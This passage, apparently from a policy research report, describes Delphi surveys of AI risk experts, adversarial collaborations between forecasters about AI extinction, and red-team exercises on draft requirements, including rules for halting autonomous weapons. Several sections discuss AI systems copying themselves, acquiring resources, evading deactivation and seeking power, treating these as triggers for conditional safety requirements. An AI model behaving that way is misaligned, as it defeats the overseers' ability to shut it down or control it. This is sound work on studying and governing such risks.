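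The policy format suits the early rounds of writing requirements, when each camp proposes hazards and safeguards and objects to the other's. The consensus format is better for facts and figures within a requirement, such as a sensor's error rate or the time an operator needs to check an image. It handles disagreements about values poorly. If one participant thinks machines must never select human targets and another thinks they may do so under supervision, there is no useful midpoint, and a median would describe a rule that neither proposed. The organisers should instead record both versions and who supports each.

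### 272 experts on 24 AI risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report a much larger consensus-style study in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025. The questions covered 24 risks from an existing catalogue, ranging from unfair discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue goals of their own.

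For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the following five years. They did this once for a "business as usual" future, with no new AI-specific safeguards, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" future, in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts. In later rounds they saw charts of the panel's answers and the written comments, and could revise their own answers.

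Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. These are some of the highest figures:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
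| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

The intervals overlap so much that the order within the table means little. Environmental harm and inequality also stayed above 10% with mitigations, and no risk fell below 5%.

These percentages are averages of personal estimates. Saeri and colleagues did not test them for consensus, and they report that experts differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, a financial loss above $100 billion or a global collapse of democracy, so two experts who both answered 20% may have been thinking mostly of different harms, such as deaths and financial losses. The organisers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot because some risks already cause more damage than that every year.

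The mitigation scenario is even harder to use. Saeri and colleagues kept its description short to avoid steering the experts, and acknowledge that people may have imagined different policies. The fall from 21.5% to 12% is therefore a sign that the experts think something affordable would help, but it cannot be attributed to any particular safeguard, such as outside testing or licensing.

The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable seven kinds of actor are to each risk and how responsible each is for dealing with it. They rated AI users and people affected by AI decisions as most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI and governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies) as most responsible. These responsibility ratings can help assign requirements, since each requirement needs somebody to carry it out. But each responsibility rating combined whether an actor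 ought to act, whether it can, and whether it contributes to the harm. A regulator might have a strong duty to act but too little technical skill to meet a requirement assigned on the basis of its rating.

Consensus on these ratings required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and over 60% to be exactly on it. Actors with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable" met this standard in 81% of cases, compared with 14% for "moderately vulnerable". The experts seem to agree on which actors are highly vulnerable but disagree on which are moderately vulnerable.

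Part of this gap may come from the test itself. If the median on a five-point scale is 5, at least half the panel must have answered 5, so the rating is already close to having 60% on the median. A median of 3 doesn't require half the panel to have answered 3. On the other hand, the one-point margin is more generous for a median of 3, where it covers three of the five possible answers, than for a median of 5, where it covers two. The paper also describes the test inconsistently. Its methods section requires over 60% on the median and a supplement over 50%, while its figure captions mention only the 90% condition. The twenty ratings of the ten-minute rule would pass with the 50% threshold but fail with the 60% one.

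When all 272 experts chose up to three risks that concerned them most, no risk dominated. Weapons and cyberattacks led with 26.8%, followed by concentration of power with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth in this list but only twentieth by severity. Someone who drew up requirements from the severity ranking alone might leave out a risk that many experts considered pressing.

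### Who was on the panel

Saeri and colleagues defined experts as people with substantial knowledge or experience of identifying, assessing or addressing the harms of AI. Nearly all had at least two years of professional work on AI risk. This is a sensible definition for ranking risks, since somebody who has never studied bioweapons can't say much about how AI might help make them. But it leaves out many people who think the risks are small, because they have had little reason to spend years on the subject.

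Recruitment probably skewed the panel further. The team invited 826 people directly or through other participants' referrals, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other participants volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. As the paper notes, people who volunteer for a long survey on the dangers of AI are likely to be more worried than those who don't. The experts also chose which risks they were qualified to rate, so the figure for dangerous capabilities comes from people who regard that as their field.

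Of the 227 panellists who stated their type of employer, 102 worked at universities and nine at frontier AI companies. Employer is only a rough guide to whether a panellist is a critic or an advocate. The published breakdown covers region, employer, gender and expertise, but not whether panellists want AI development to go ahead, so readers cannot use it to compute agreement among critics and among advocates separately. A high level of agreement might only mean that few advocates took part.

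The bias probably matters more for the percentages than for the list of hazards, because the panel could greatly overestimate how likely a hazard is and still be right that it exists. Saeri and colleagues cite research showing that specialists often give extreme outcomes a much higher probability than do superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. They describe their own averages as consistent with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but this is a loose fit, since a forecast of 2.2% would be within a factor of ten of 21.5%.

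One alternative is to put the same questions to separate groups. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey that asked AI experts, superforecasters and the general public about catastrophes, cybercrime and other harms. Separate results show where the groups differ, which a pooled average would hide. A requirements study could do the same with critics and advocates. It could ask every candidate for the panel whether companies should build more capable models faster, at the present pace, more slowly or not at all, and then recruit equal numbers from each side.

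The panel did hear some of the advocates' arguments. One expert wrote that users should bear more responsibility than developers, because a knife-maker who had to answer for every stabbing would end up selling blunt knives. An analyst could turn this worry into a requirement on safeguards: "A new safeguard must not lower a model's score on an agreed set of legitimate tasks by more than 5%." The 5% figure is a placeholder. A panel where everyone worked on harms could easily miss a requirement like this.

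### Better reasons or pressure to conform

Answers in a Delphi study usually move closer together. This could be because people learn from each other or because they dislike standing out. Anonymity removes only some of the pressure to conform, because an expert who sees that 85% of the panel disagrees still knows that they are in a minority.

Dalkey tested the method at RAND in 1968, mostly on students from the University of California, Los Angeles. They estimated quantities they did not know but could reason about, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. Between rounds they normally saw only the median and quartiles of the group's answers. Their answers converged, and the median's accuracy improved more often than it worsened, though the improvement was small.

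Face-to-face discussion did slightly worse than anonymous feedback. In one trial with ten people and 20 questions, the anonymous groups were closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussion groups on 7, a difference that could easily be chance. In a second trial, anonymous feedback improved the median answer on 8 of 20 questions and worsened it on 4. When the same people then discussed the questions in small groups, the median improved on 9 questions and worsened on 8.

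How much participants changed their answers depended on how far their first answer was from the group's median, as one would expect from conformity, but also on how far it was from the true value. Nobody could see the true value, so the second effect must have come from what people already knew, and pressure to conform cannot explain it on its own. But participants usually saw no reasons for the other answers, so their improvement isn't evidence that good arguments persuade people in a Delphi study.

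Agreement was also a weak sign of accuracy. Across individual questions, the correlation between the spread of answers and the error was only 0.26, where 1 would mean that error rises exactly in step with spread. On average, error grew with spread, but the error was larger than random variation between people would produce. The students shared some of their mistakes, which averaging cannot remove.

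These results are hard to apply to safety requirements. Researchers could use an almanac to check that the students had moved in the right direction, but they have no such reference for how long a weapon may search without fresh images, and even less for whether a machine may select a human target. When people revise a value judgement toward the median, organisers cannot independently tell whether the change was an improvement. *Delphi Critique* assesses the method against professional standards for experiments and opinion surveys, and finds that conventional studies fall short of many of them, including those for sampling, reliability and validity.

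Seeking consensus can also remove detail. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) lists loss of "conditional nuance" among the weaknesses of Delphi and similar methods. A panel that begins with "ten minutes over land, an hour over open sea" and ends with "recent images" has reached agreement by making the requirement vaguer.

Saeri and colleagues showed their panel charts and the experts' comments, with an AI-written summary above the comments. The summary for AI systems that pursue their own goals covered both the worried majority and the doubters, who thought that current systems have no real goals. Because the experts saw the charts and comments together, the design can't separate the influence of the majority's size from that of its arguments. The survey also filled in each person's earlier answers, which saved effort but made it easy to leave them unchanged. Fifty-eight people did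 not finish, and if dissenters were more likely to leave, their absence would account for some of the final agreement.

A requirements study could test directly for conformity by showing half the panel only the reasons and the other half only the percentages. If the second half changes its ratings just as much, the arguments probably have little influence. The organisers could also ask everyone who changes a rating to name the comment that persuaded them. People don't always know why they change their minds, but if an expert can't name a comment, the organisers have a reason to prefer that expert's first-round answer.

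### From ranked risks to requirements

Saeri and colleagues asked what could go wrong and who should deal with it, but not which safeguards would work or what they would cost. They suggest a separate Delphi study for those questions. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a smaller Delphi study run at RAND. In January and February 2025, 24 experts in the United States assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds.

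The experts were not very hopeful about any of the categories. The two most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors were among the least promising. The panel also became more doubtful about the feasibility of most categories over the rounds. Conformity would mainly narrow the spread of answers, so a general shift toward doubt suggests another cause, perhaps the panel's own arguments or the news, since a new US administration took office in the middle of the study.

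The experts were judging feasibility as well as desirability, and they thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years. A safeguard can do badly on such a test because politicians won't adopt it, even if it would work. Treating this result as a ranking of requirements would therefore favour voluntary standards, which are the weakest kind because they are diluted from the start. The European panel, with its separate questions and almost no one from industry, firmly rejected self-regulation. The two panels differed in country, membership and question wording, so their results don't contradict each other, but either one alone could badly mislead readers about what "the experts" want.

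Two other surveys offer models for better questions. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts how effective 27 measures would be against large-scale risks from general-purpose AI. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked experts how far they agreed with 98 statements. Participants generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that different thresholds should trigger different responses, such as closer scrutiny, extra safeguards or a pause in development. Neither survey was a Delphi study that divided experts into camps, but both asked about proposals for action, and experts can accept, reject or amend a proposal but not a risk.

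A further round could build on the results of Saeri and colleagues, starting with the five risks that stayed above 10%. For each, the organisers would write out several hazards and draft a requirement for the actor the panel held most responsible. For cyberattacks, one draft might read: "Before releasing a model, its developer must give an outside team 30 days to try to produce working malware with it, and must hold the release if the team succeeds." A panel with equal numbers of critics and advocates would then rate separately whether the requirement would prevent harm, whether the developer could comply, whether an inspector could check it, and whether it is worth the cost.

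The experts' written comments would supply more draft requirements. One panellist observed that many developers switch on their cloud provider's bias detection and trust that it works. No rating of "unfair discrimination" would reveal this hazard. The comment suggests a requirement: "A provider that sells a bias-detection tool must publish how many biased outputs the tool misses in a standard test."

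Anyone who rejects a draft would have to propose the smallest change that would make it acceptable, or say that no change would. The organisers would send these amendments back to the panel alongside the original wording. An advocate might ask for 15 days instead of 30, in which case the rule would still be checkable and another round could settle the number. If an amendment replaces "must hold the release" with "should consider holding the release", everyone can see that the rule is weaker, and the critics can say whether they would still sign it.

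The organisers would report how much support each draft has in each camp. They would keep drafts that only one camp accepts, along with the other camp's reasons for rejecting them. For disputes that remain, Saeri and colleagues suggest adversarial collaboration, in which the opponents work on the disagreement together.

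## Adversarial collaboration between people who disagree about AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree research their dispute together under agreed rules to find out what divides them and what evidence would settle it. Scientists usually choose disputes that an experiment can resolve. No experiment can show whether AI will wipe out humanity, so in 2023 two groups with very different forecasts looked for events they could observe by 2030 that would change their minds. After eight weeks they disagreed almost as much as before. Their questions are still useful because an event that would change people's minds is worth measuring. A requirement can specify who must measure it and what they must do about the result.

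### Kahneman's procedure

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who coined the term "adversarial collaboration", thought the usual exchange of hostile papers and replies wasted effort. In his procedure, each side first describes the other's view until the other accepts the description as fair. Before anyone collects data, both sides agree on tests and on which results would count against each side. A neutral arbiter can run the tests and settle disputes about them. The opponents then publish the results together, along with their remaining disagreements. Kahneman told Big Think that they can write up their findings "in two voices", so neither has to accept the other's interpretation.

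In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) applied adversarial collaboration to a well-known error. If a description makes a woman sound like a feminist, many people judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. This cannot be true, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig held that the error disappears when researchers ask for frequencies, such as how many of 100 such women are bank tellers. He also suspected that some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as two groups added together, and proposed the clearer phrases "and are" and "who are". Kahneman agreed with his prediction for "who are" but not for "and are". Mellers was the arbiter.

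Asking for frequencies did not by itself remove the error with any of the phrases. When the researchers removed the filler questions (extra items mixed in with the ones under study), the error disappeared with Hertwig's phrases. The two men still interpreted the findings differently, but they now had a description of the conditions under which the error appears, which is more useful than arguing over whether it is real. AI safety requirements also need to describe the conditions under which a failure appears.

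Few adversarial collaborations end with a participant switching sides. Kahneman went further in a lecture called *Adversarial Collaboration*, saying "People don't change their minds." *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such a collaboration. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that they hadn't, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as "complicated".

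Collaborators who must agree on a test may also settle on a minor question. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, warns that a test on which every theory makes a prediction may concern only a peripheral part of each. Similarly, a weapons manufacturer and an opponent might agree to test how well a sensor recognises tanks in an empty desert, when their real dispute is about civilians in a crowded street.

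### Eight weeks of argument about extinction

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave human extinction from AI a much higher chance than superforecasters did. Neither group persuaded the other. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly heard the case for concern, so the Institute ran a smaller and more intensive study in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). *Risk Analysis* published an article on the study in December 2025, but the data date from just after the release of GPT-4.

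The eleven "sceptical" participants, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the chance of extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, had recommended or approved them. Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years.

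These groups do not correspond exactly to critics and advocates. Someone can think extinction very unlikely and still want tight limits on AI, and many of the sceptics described themselves as concerned about its risks. The study therefore shows how people with different forecasts deal with each other. It is less informative about people with different commercial or political interests, who may have reason to resist a requirement even when they accept the forecast behind it.

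The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, partly because the sceptics had extra reading and three question sessions with outside experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which each summarised the other's view and then both tried to think of cruxes. Moderators joined most of the calls and intervened when discussion on the online forum became combative.

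The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. At the end, the most worried sceptic forecast 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group forecast 2.4%, so the two ranges still did not overlap. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six attributed the change to how policymakers and the public had reacted to AI that spring, which they could have followed without the study. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and a tenth sceptic only corrected a typing error.

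Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main cause of the gap. In a final survey, each side listed the best arguments for both positions, and the lists largely matched. Concerned participants could explain that killing every human is hard and that the case for expecting extinction relies mostly on theory. Sceptics could explain that alignment, meaning getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, is an unsolved problem and that competition discourages caution. But summarising an argument is a fairly weak test of understanding, and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

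Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the dispute to assumptions that go well beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The sceptics also gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated. This preference helps anyone writing requirements, because an inspector can run a demonstration. Koçak and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the sources of disagreement from podcast transcripts, in which forecasts and causal claims made up most of the root disagreements.

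### How to score a crux

The researchers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants then made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four. Rosenberg and colleagues score a crux by its value of information, which is how much its answer would change a person's forecast, weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is. An event that would shock everyone but almost certainly won't happen is a weak crux, since people expect to learn little from waiting for it.

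Let U be the catastrophe, C the crux event and *p* the person's present forecast of U. The score is:

Value of information = P(C) × D(P(U if C)) + (1 − P(C)) × D(P(U if not C))

D(*q*) measures how far a new forecast *q* is from the present one:

D(*q*) = *q* × log(*q* ÷ *p*) + (1 − *q*) × log((1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *p*))

The logarithms are to base 10. D, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the forecast stays the same and grows as the forecast moves in either direction. A move from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more under D than under the plain difference in percentage points. This suits the sceptics, who would regard such a doubling as important.

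Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown, and if that happened, her forecast would rise to 28%. Her two possible future forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average 20%, so her forecast would have to fall to about 15.7% if it did not happen. D is 0.00797 for the rise and 0.00267 for the fall, so the score is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267, or about 0.0045.

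To interpret that number, Alice compares it with the score of the best possible question, one that would tell her for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone whose forecast is 20%, that question scores about 0.217, so the crux scores 2.08% of the maximum. She expects the answer to move her forecast by 5.6 percentage points, up or down. The crux is about as informative for her as the leading cruxes were for the concerned group.

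Of the questions that would be settled before 2030, the most informative for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk, which had 2.43% of the maximum informativeness for the median participant. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more, which had 1.15%. If the alignment researchers did halve their estimates, the median sceptic's estimate would not change. The groups expect the researchers to stay worried, which would make concerned participants slightly more worried and widen the gap between the groups.

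A second score measures how much the answer would narrow the gap between two people. The best crux by this measure is whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The researchers paired every sceptic with every concerned participant. This crux scored highest for 49 of the 121 pairs, and no other crux scored highest for more than seven.

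The pair with the median score, whom the study calls Blake and Yael, shows how little even this crux would settle:

| | Blake (sceptical) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of catastrophe today | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If testers find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that they will | 15% | 31.5% | |

Rosenberg and colleagues combine Yael's and Blake's estimates of the chance that the testers will find the abilities into a single figure of about 22%. Using this figure to weight the gap after each possible result gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than today's. On the study's logarithmic scale, the reduction is 5.35%. Almost all the convergence would come from the testers not finding the abilities, which would reassure Yael a little. If they did find them, Blake would hardly react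 and the two would be further apart than they are now.

Small samples and quick forecasts make the scores unreliable. The researchers asked the question about self-copying twice, with slightly different wording. The concerned participants' median forecast of a yes was 40% after about ten minutes' thought and 25% after about an hour. The sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe if the answer was yes was 0.25% in the quick version and 1% in the longer one. Rosenberg and colleagues say that only a few rankings were reliable once they allowed for chance.

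### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups came much closer when they considered a longer period and a wider range of harms. These included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average wellbeing to below 4 out of 10. The figures are medians:

| Chance of at least one of these harms from AI | Sceptical | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
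| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Over the whole thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The sceptics' periods add up to more than their total because each figure is a separate median. Both groups also expected AI to outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance, and the concerned gave it 88%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics pointed out that some important tasks may still need people, that physical skills may take longer to develop than mental ones, and that society may decide not to deploy such systems widely.

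A forecast for the year 3023 is hard to interpret, and many participants stressed that they had little confidence in such long-range numbers. The agreement still affects how to write requirements, because sceptics expect most of the danger to come after 2100. They therefore have a reason to oppose a sunset clause that would end a monitoring duty after ten years.

The sceptics also rated one hazard as more likely than the concerned group did. They gave a 4% chance that human misuse of AI would cause a large drop in wellbeing by 2100, compared with 2% for the concerned group. Someone who took requirements only from the group most worried about extinction could easily give misuse too little attention. This is modest evidence that a list drawn from both groups will be more complete.

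### From a crux to a conditional requirement

A crux can trigger a conditional requirement once it has a threshold and an agreed response. The measures below and the 100-fold and $10 million figures come from three of the study's cruxes. The responses are illustrations, and no participant proposed or endorsed them.

| What to measure | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | An outside team sees it do all three in the same trial | The developer must cut the model off from outside networks within 24 hours and must not reconnect it until a second team has approved new safeguards. |
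| The computing power needed to match the best score on a leading benchmark | A 100-fold fall within one month | The developer must not start a larger training run until outside reviewers have explained the fall. |
| Power-seeking by a system that cost at least $10 million, such as opening a bank account on its own initiative | One confirmed case | The developer must disable the system and report the case to the regulator within three days. |

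Suppose the first response under the rule would cost a developer $100 million. The median sceptic gave the trigger a 1% chance of being met, so a sceptic would expect the rule to cost $1 million on average. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance and would expect a cost of $25 million, but would think the money well spent. Both groups could therefore accept the rule. If the trigger were met, the median sceptic's forecast of catastrophe would rise tenfold, to 1%, which one sceptic described as a high risk. So the two groups could agree that the event would justify a strong response, even though their estimates of its likelihood differ by a factor of 25.

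This kind of agreement is possible partly because the groups disagree. Sceptics accept an expensive response because they think it will probably never be needed. If they came to think the trigger was likely, the expected cost would rise and they would be more tempted to renegotiate. The testing also costs money from the start, whether or not it finds anything, so the rule has some cost even for people who doubt the danger.

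The concerned side also gives something up by accepting a conditional requirement, because it offers no protection until somebody detects the warning sign. Many concerned participants would want precautions before then. Even if the testers found nothing by the end of 2030, the median concerned participant would still put the chance of catastrophe at 22.78%. A conditional rule is therefore a useful addition to a list of requirements, but it weakens the list if it replaces a precaution that one camp wanted from the beginning.

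Some good cruxes are unsuitable as triggers for safety requirements. A rule to stop if three of five named researchers change their minds would depend on people whose judgement the other camp does not trust, and it would encourage lobbying. A year of global economic growth above 15% was the most informative event for the concerned group, but participants disagreed about what it would mean. Some thought it would show that people can control very powerful AI, while others saw a sign of danger. Another of the study's cruxes was a pair of incidents in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. Sceptics would raise their forecast to about 1.3% in response, but a safety requirement triggered by these incidents would come too late to prevent the deaths.

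Ranking requirements by their scores as cruxes would also be a mistake. A law that makes developers test models before deployment scored zero for the median member of both groups. The score measures how much people would learn from hearing that the law had passed, not how useful they think testing is, and the concerned group already gave the law an 80% chance of passing. Participants also seem to have considered everything the news would imply. A strict new law might reduce the risk but also be a sign that something had gone badly wrong, and the two effects could cancel out.

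People can reach this sort of agreement without scoring any cruxes. *AI 2027* is a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and *AI as Normal Technology* is an essay that expects slower change. Their authors have published a joint statement on what they agree about.

### Thresholds that people dispute or pass too early

When a safety requirement applies only after a certain test result, part of the argument shifts from how likely a catastrophe is to what the result means. One sceptic in the study, James, objected that a model might have the three abilities only barely, or show them in a test without ever using them outside one. A commenter on the report pointed out that "evade deactivation" could mean either renting servers from several cloud companies, so that another copy starts when one stops, or breaking into secure private computing centres, which is far harder. A developer who wanted to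 avoid the agreed response could insist on the harder definition.

Some concerned participants would even see a positive result as good news, because it would show that the tests were working or would prompt a policy response while there was still time. The second reason assumes that somebody will act. That assumption is more reasonable if a requirement sets out the response in advance and specifies who decides whether the threshold has been met.

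Camps can expose such disputes early by discussing hypothetical results. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey in which eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would accelerate in several hypothetical scenarios, and how this would affect society. They ran it because people disagree about what measurements of AI's research ability imply. To check a safety requirement in a similar way, an arbiter could write a dozen imaginary test reports, several of them borderline, and ask both camps which ones should trigger the required response. If the camps disagree about a report, the threshold needs rewriting.

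Speed is a more serious problem. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* how accurate participants were on the 38 of its 172 questions whose answers were by then known. Both superforecasters and experts had given low chances to the AI progress that took place:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
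|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The sceptics in the 2023 study came from this tournament, but the Institute recruited the concerned group separately. The experts' column is therefore only a rough guide to how the concerned group would have done. The experts' forecasts were more accurate, but they too thought the actual outcomes unlikely.

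This weakens the case for conditional requirements in one respect. A sceptic who accepts a burdensome response because its trigger has a 2% chance of being met may face that response three years later. The developer will then have customers waiting for the model and a strong incentive to argue that the test was unfair. Both camps would do better to assume that the trigger will be met and ask whether they would still accept the response.

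Track records cannot show which camp should set the thresholds, because the Institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on the questions it scored and beliefs about long-term risk. Forecasters also don't always underestimate progress. The same people were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so making every threshold stricter would not correct for their errors in general.

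A more recent survey shows how soon a threshold can be reached. METR measures the longest software tasks a model can complete at least 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened a survey on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

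Suppose a requirement had set a threshold of three hours and given developers until December to prepare, in line with the public's forecast. The model would have passed it in May. A developer who started to prepare on the day the survey opened would have had 18 days. Responses that take months to organise, such as moving a model to more secure computers, need a much earlier trigger or must be ready before testing begins.

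The wording of the requirement can remove some of the delay. Under "The developer must stop if a test finds the ability", the model keeps running while people argue about the test. Under "The developer must not release a model until an outside team has tested it and found no such ability", an unresolved dispute keeps the model unreleased. Advocates would find the second version harder to accept, since a false alarm or a slow tester could delay a release by months. The second version also doesn't prevent a model from causing harm inside the company before release, so the developer would need to test during training as well.

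### Using AI to organise the disagreement

The 2023 study needed about 35 hours of moderated calls and more than a thousand hours of participants' time. Language models could take over some of the organising. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used them in a dispute about how people judge the share of minority faces in a display. Both camps wanted to know whether people overestimate that share even more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority in the viewer's own community.

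The models extracted and organised each camp's claims, which helped the team find the central disagreements. They also generated first designs for experiments, which the human researchers refined into two experiments, registering their plans in advance. Participants overestimated the share of minority faces, more so when the faces belonged to a minority in their community. After seeing the results, the two camps' levels of confidence in the main hypotheses moved closer together.

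Mellers, Yuan and colleagues did not compare this with a collaboration that had no help from AI, so the models may have contributed little to the outcome. Unlike the forecasters of 2023, the camps also had an experiment that could answer their question within the life of the project. Some disputes about requirements can be tested in the same way. Opponents can test together in a few weeks whether an operator can check an image in ten seconds, or whether a safeguard stops a model from writing malware, without addressing the probability of extinction.

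Mellers, Yuan and colleagues suggest that an AI tool can also act as an impartial observer and make the process seem fairer. Its impartiality is harder to accept when the dispute is about AI, because the company that built the tool may have to comply with the resulting requirements. The camps could each use a model from a different developer and compare the lists of disagreements. Each camp should also correct the AI's summary of that camp's view before anyone drafts a test, as human opponents are asked to do in Kahneman's procedure.

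## Red-team–blue-team exercises on a draft set of requirements

In a red-team–blue-team exercise, a blue team drafts a set of requirements and a red team looks for what the draft misses or gets wrong. The blue team then has to fix each fault or explain why it is not a fault. Red teams in computer security and AI development usually attack a working system, but here the red team attacks a document, so the exercise can start before anyone has built anything. Unlike partners in an adversarial collaboration, the two teams don't have to agree on a test.

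### How a round works

The blue team writes each requirement with the hazard it addresses and the reason it should work. The red team replies in writing with hazards the draft has missed, loopholes that allow the harm without breaking the rule, and ways to comply on paper only. Each objection has to describe how things would go wrong. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) found in *Defeater Cards* that several published doubts about safety arguments amounted to little more than "Unless it doesn't work", which gives a blue team nothing to fix.

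The blue team then amends the requirement or rebuts the objection. A referee from neither camp records both sides' reasons and lists every objection the red team still maintains, but does not decide who is right.

Critics are the obvious red team for a manufacturer's draft requirements, but the critics' own drafts also need red-teaming by people who know the technology. The two groups should therefore swap roles and repeat the exercise.

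### Two rounds on one requirement

Suppose the blue team's draft for an autonomous weapon reads, "A human must be able to halt the system at any time after launch." The team includes this requirement because an operator may notice civilians whom the sensors have missed. The exchange below is invented, and its figures are placeholders.

| Red team's objection | Kind | Blue team's answer |
|---|---|---|
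| Jamming could keep the command from reaching the weapon. | Missed hazard | Amends: the weapon must break off by itself if it loses contact. |
| A weapon that cuts its motor in flight will fall, still armed, on whoever is below. | Missed hazard | Amends: the rule must say what the weapon does after the command. |
| "A human" could be a factory technician who never watches the attack. | Loophole | Amends: the rule must require a named operator. |
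| One operator could sit in front of forty stop buttons. | Compliance on paper | Amends: each operator may supervise at most four weapons. |
| Troops near the target may see civilians first but cannot stop the weapon. | Missed hazard | Rebuts: an enemy who captured their handset could stop every attack. The troops can radio the operator. |

The second draft reads: "A named operator, in charge of no more than four weapons, must be able to call off an attack with a single command. Within five seconds of the command, or after 30 seconds without radio contact, the weapon must stop searching, fly to a listed safe area and disarm itself."

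In the second round, the red team attacks the amendments. The listed safe area may have since filled with refugees. A weapon two seconds from impact does not have five seconds to respond to a command, so the manufacturer could blame the operator for every late command. The manufacturer could also pass the test on a clear day with an operator who knows the command is coming. The blue team accepts all three objections. The weapon must now check the safe area with its camera before it lands, the operator's screen must show how much time remains to call off the attack, and inspectors must test the command without warning.

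One remaining objection is that an enemy who jams the radio for 30 seconds can now send every weapon home. An air force officer is more likely to raise this than a campaigner, which is another reason to swap roles. The blue team answers that a weapon nobody can call off should go home. The teams agree on what jamming would do but disagree about how much military usefulness to give up for control, and more redrafting will not settle that. The referee records the objection as open, along with each team's preferred wording. The limit of four weapons per operator also stays open, but a trial could settle it.

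### Misuse cases and anti-goals

A red team that relies on inspiration will probably find the faults its members already had in mind. Software engineers have developed more systematic ways to search for faults.

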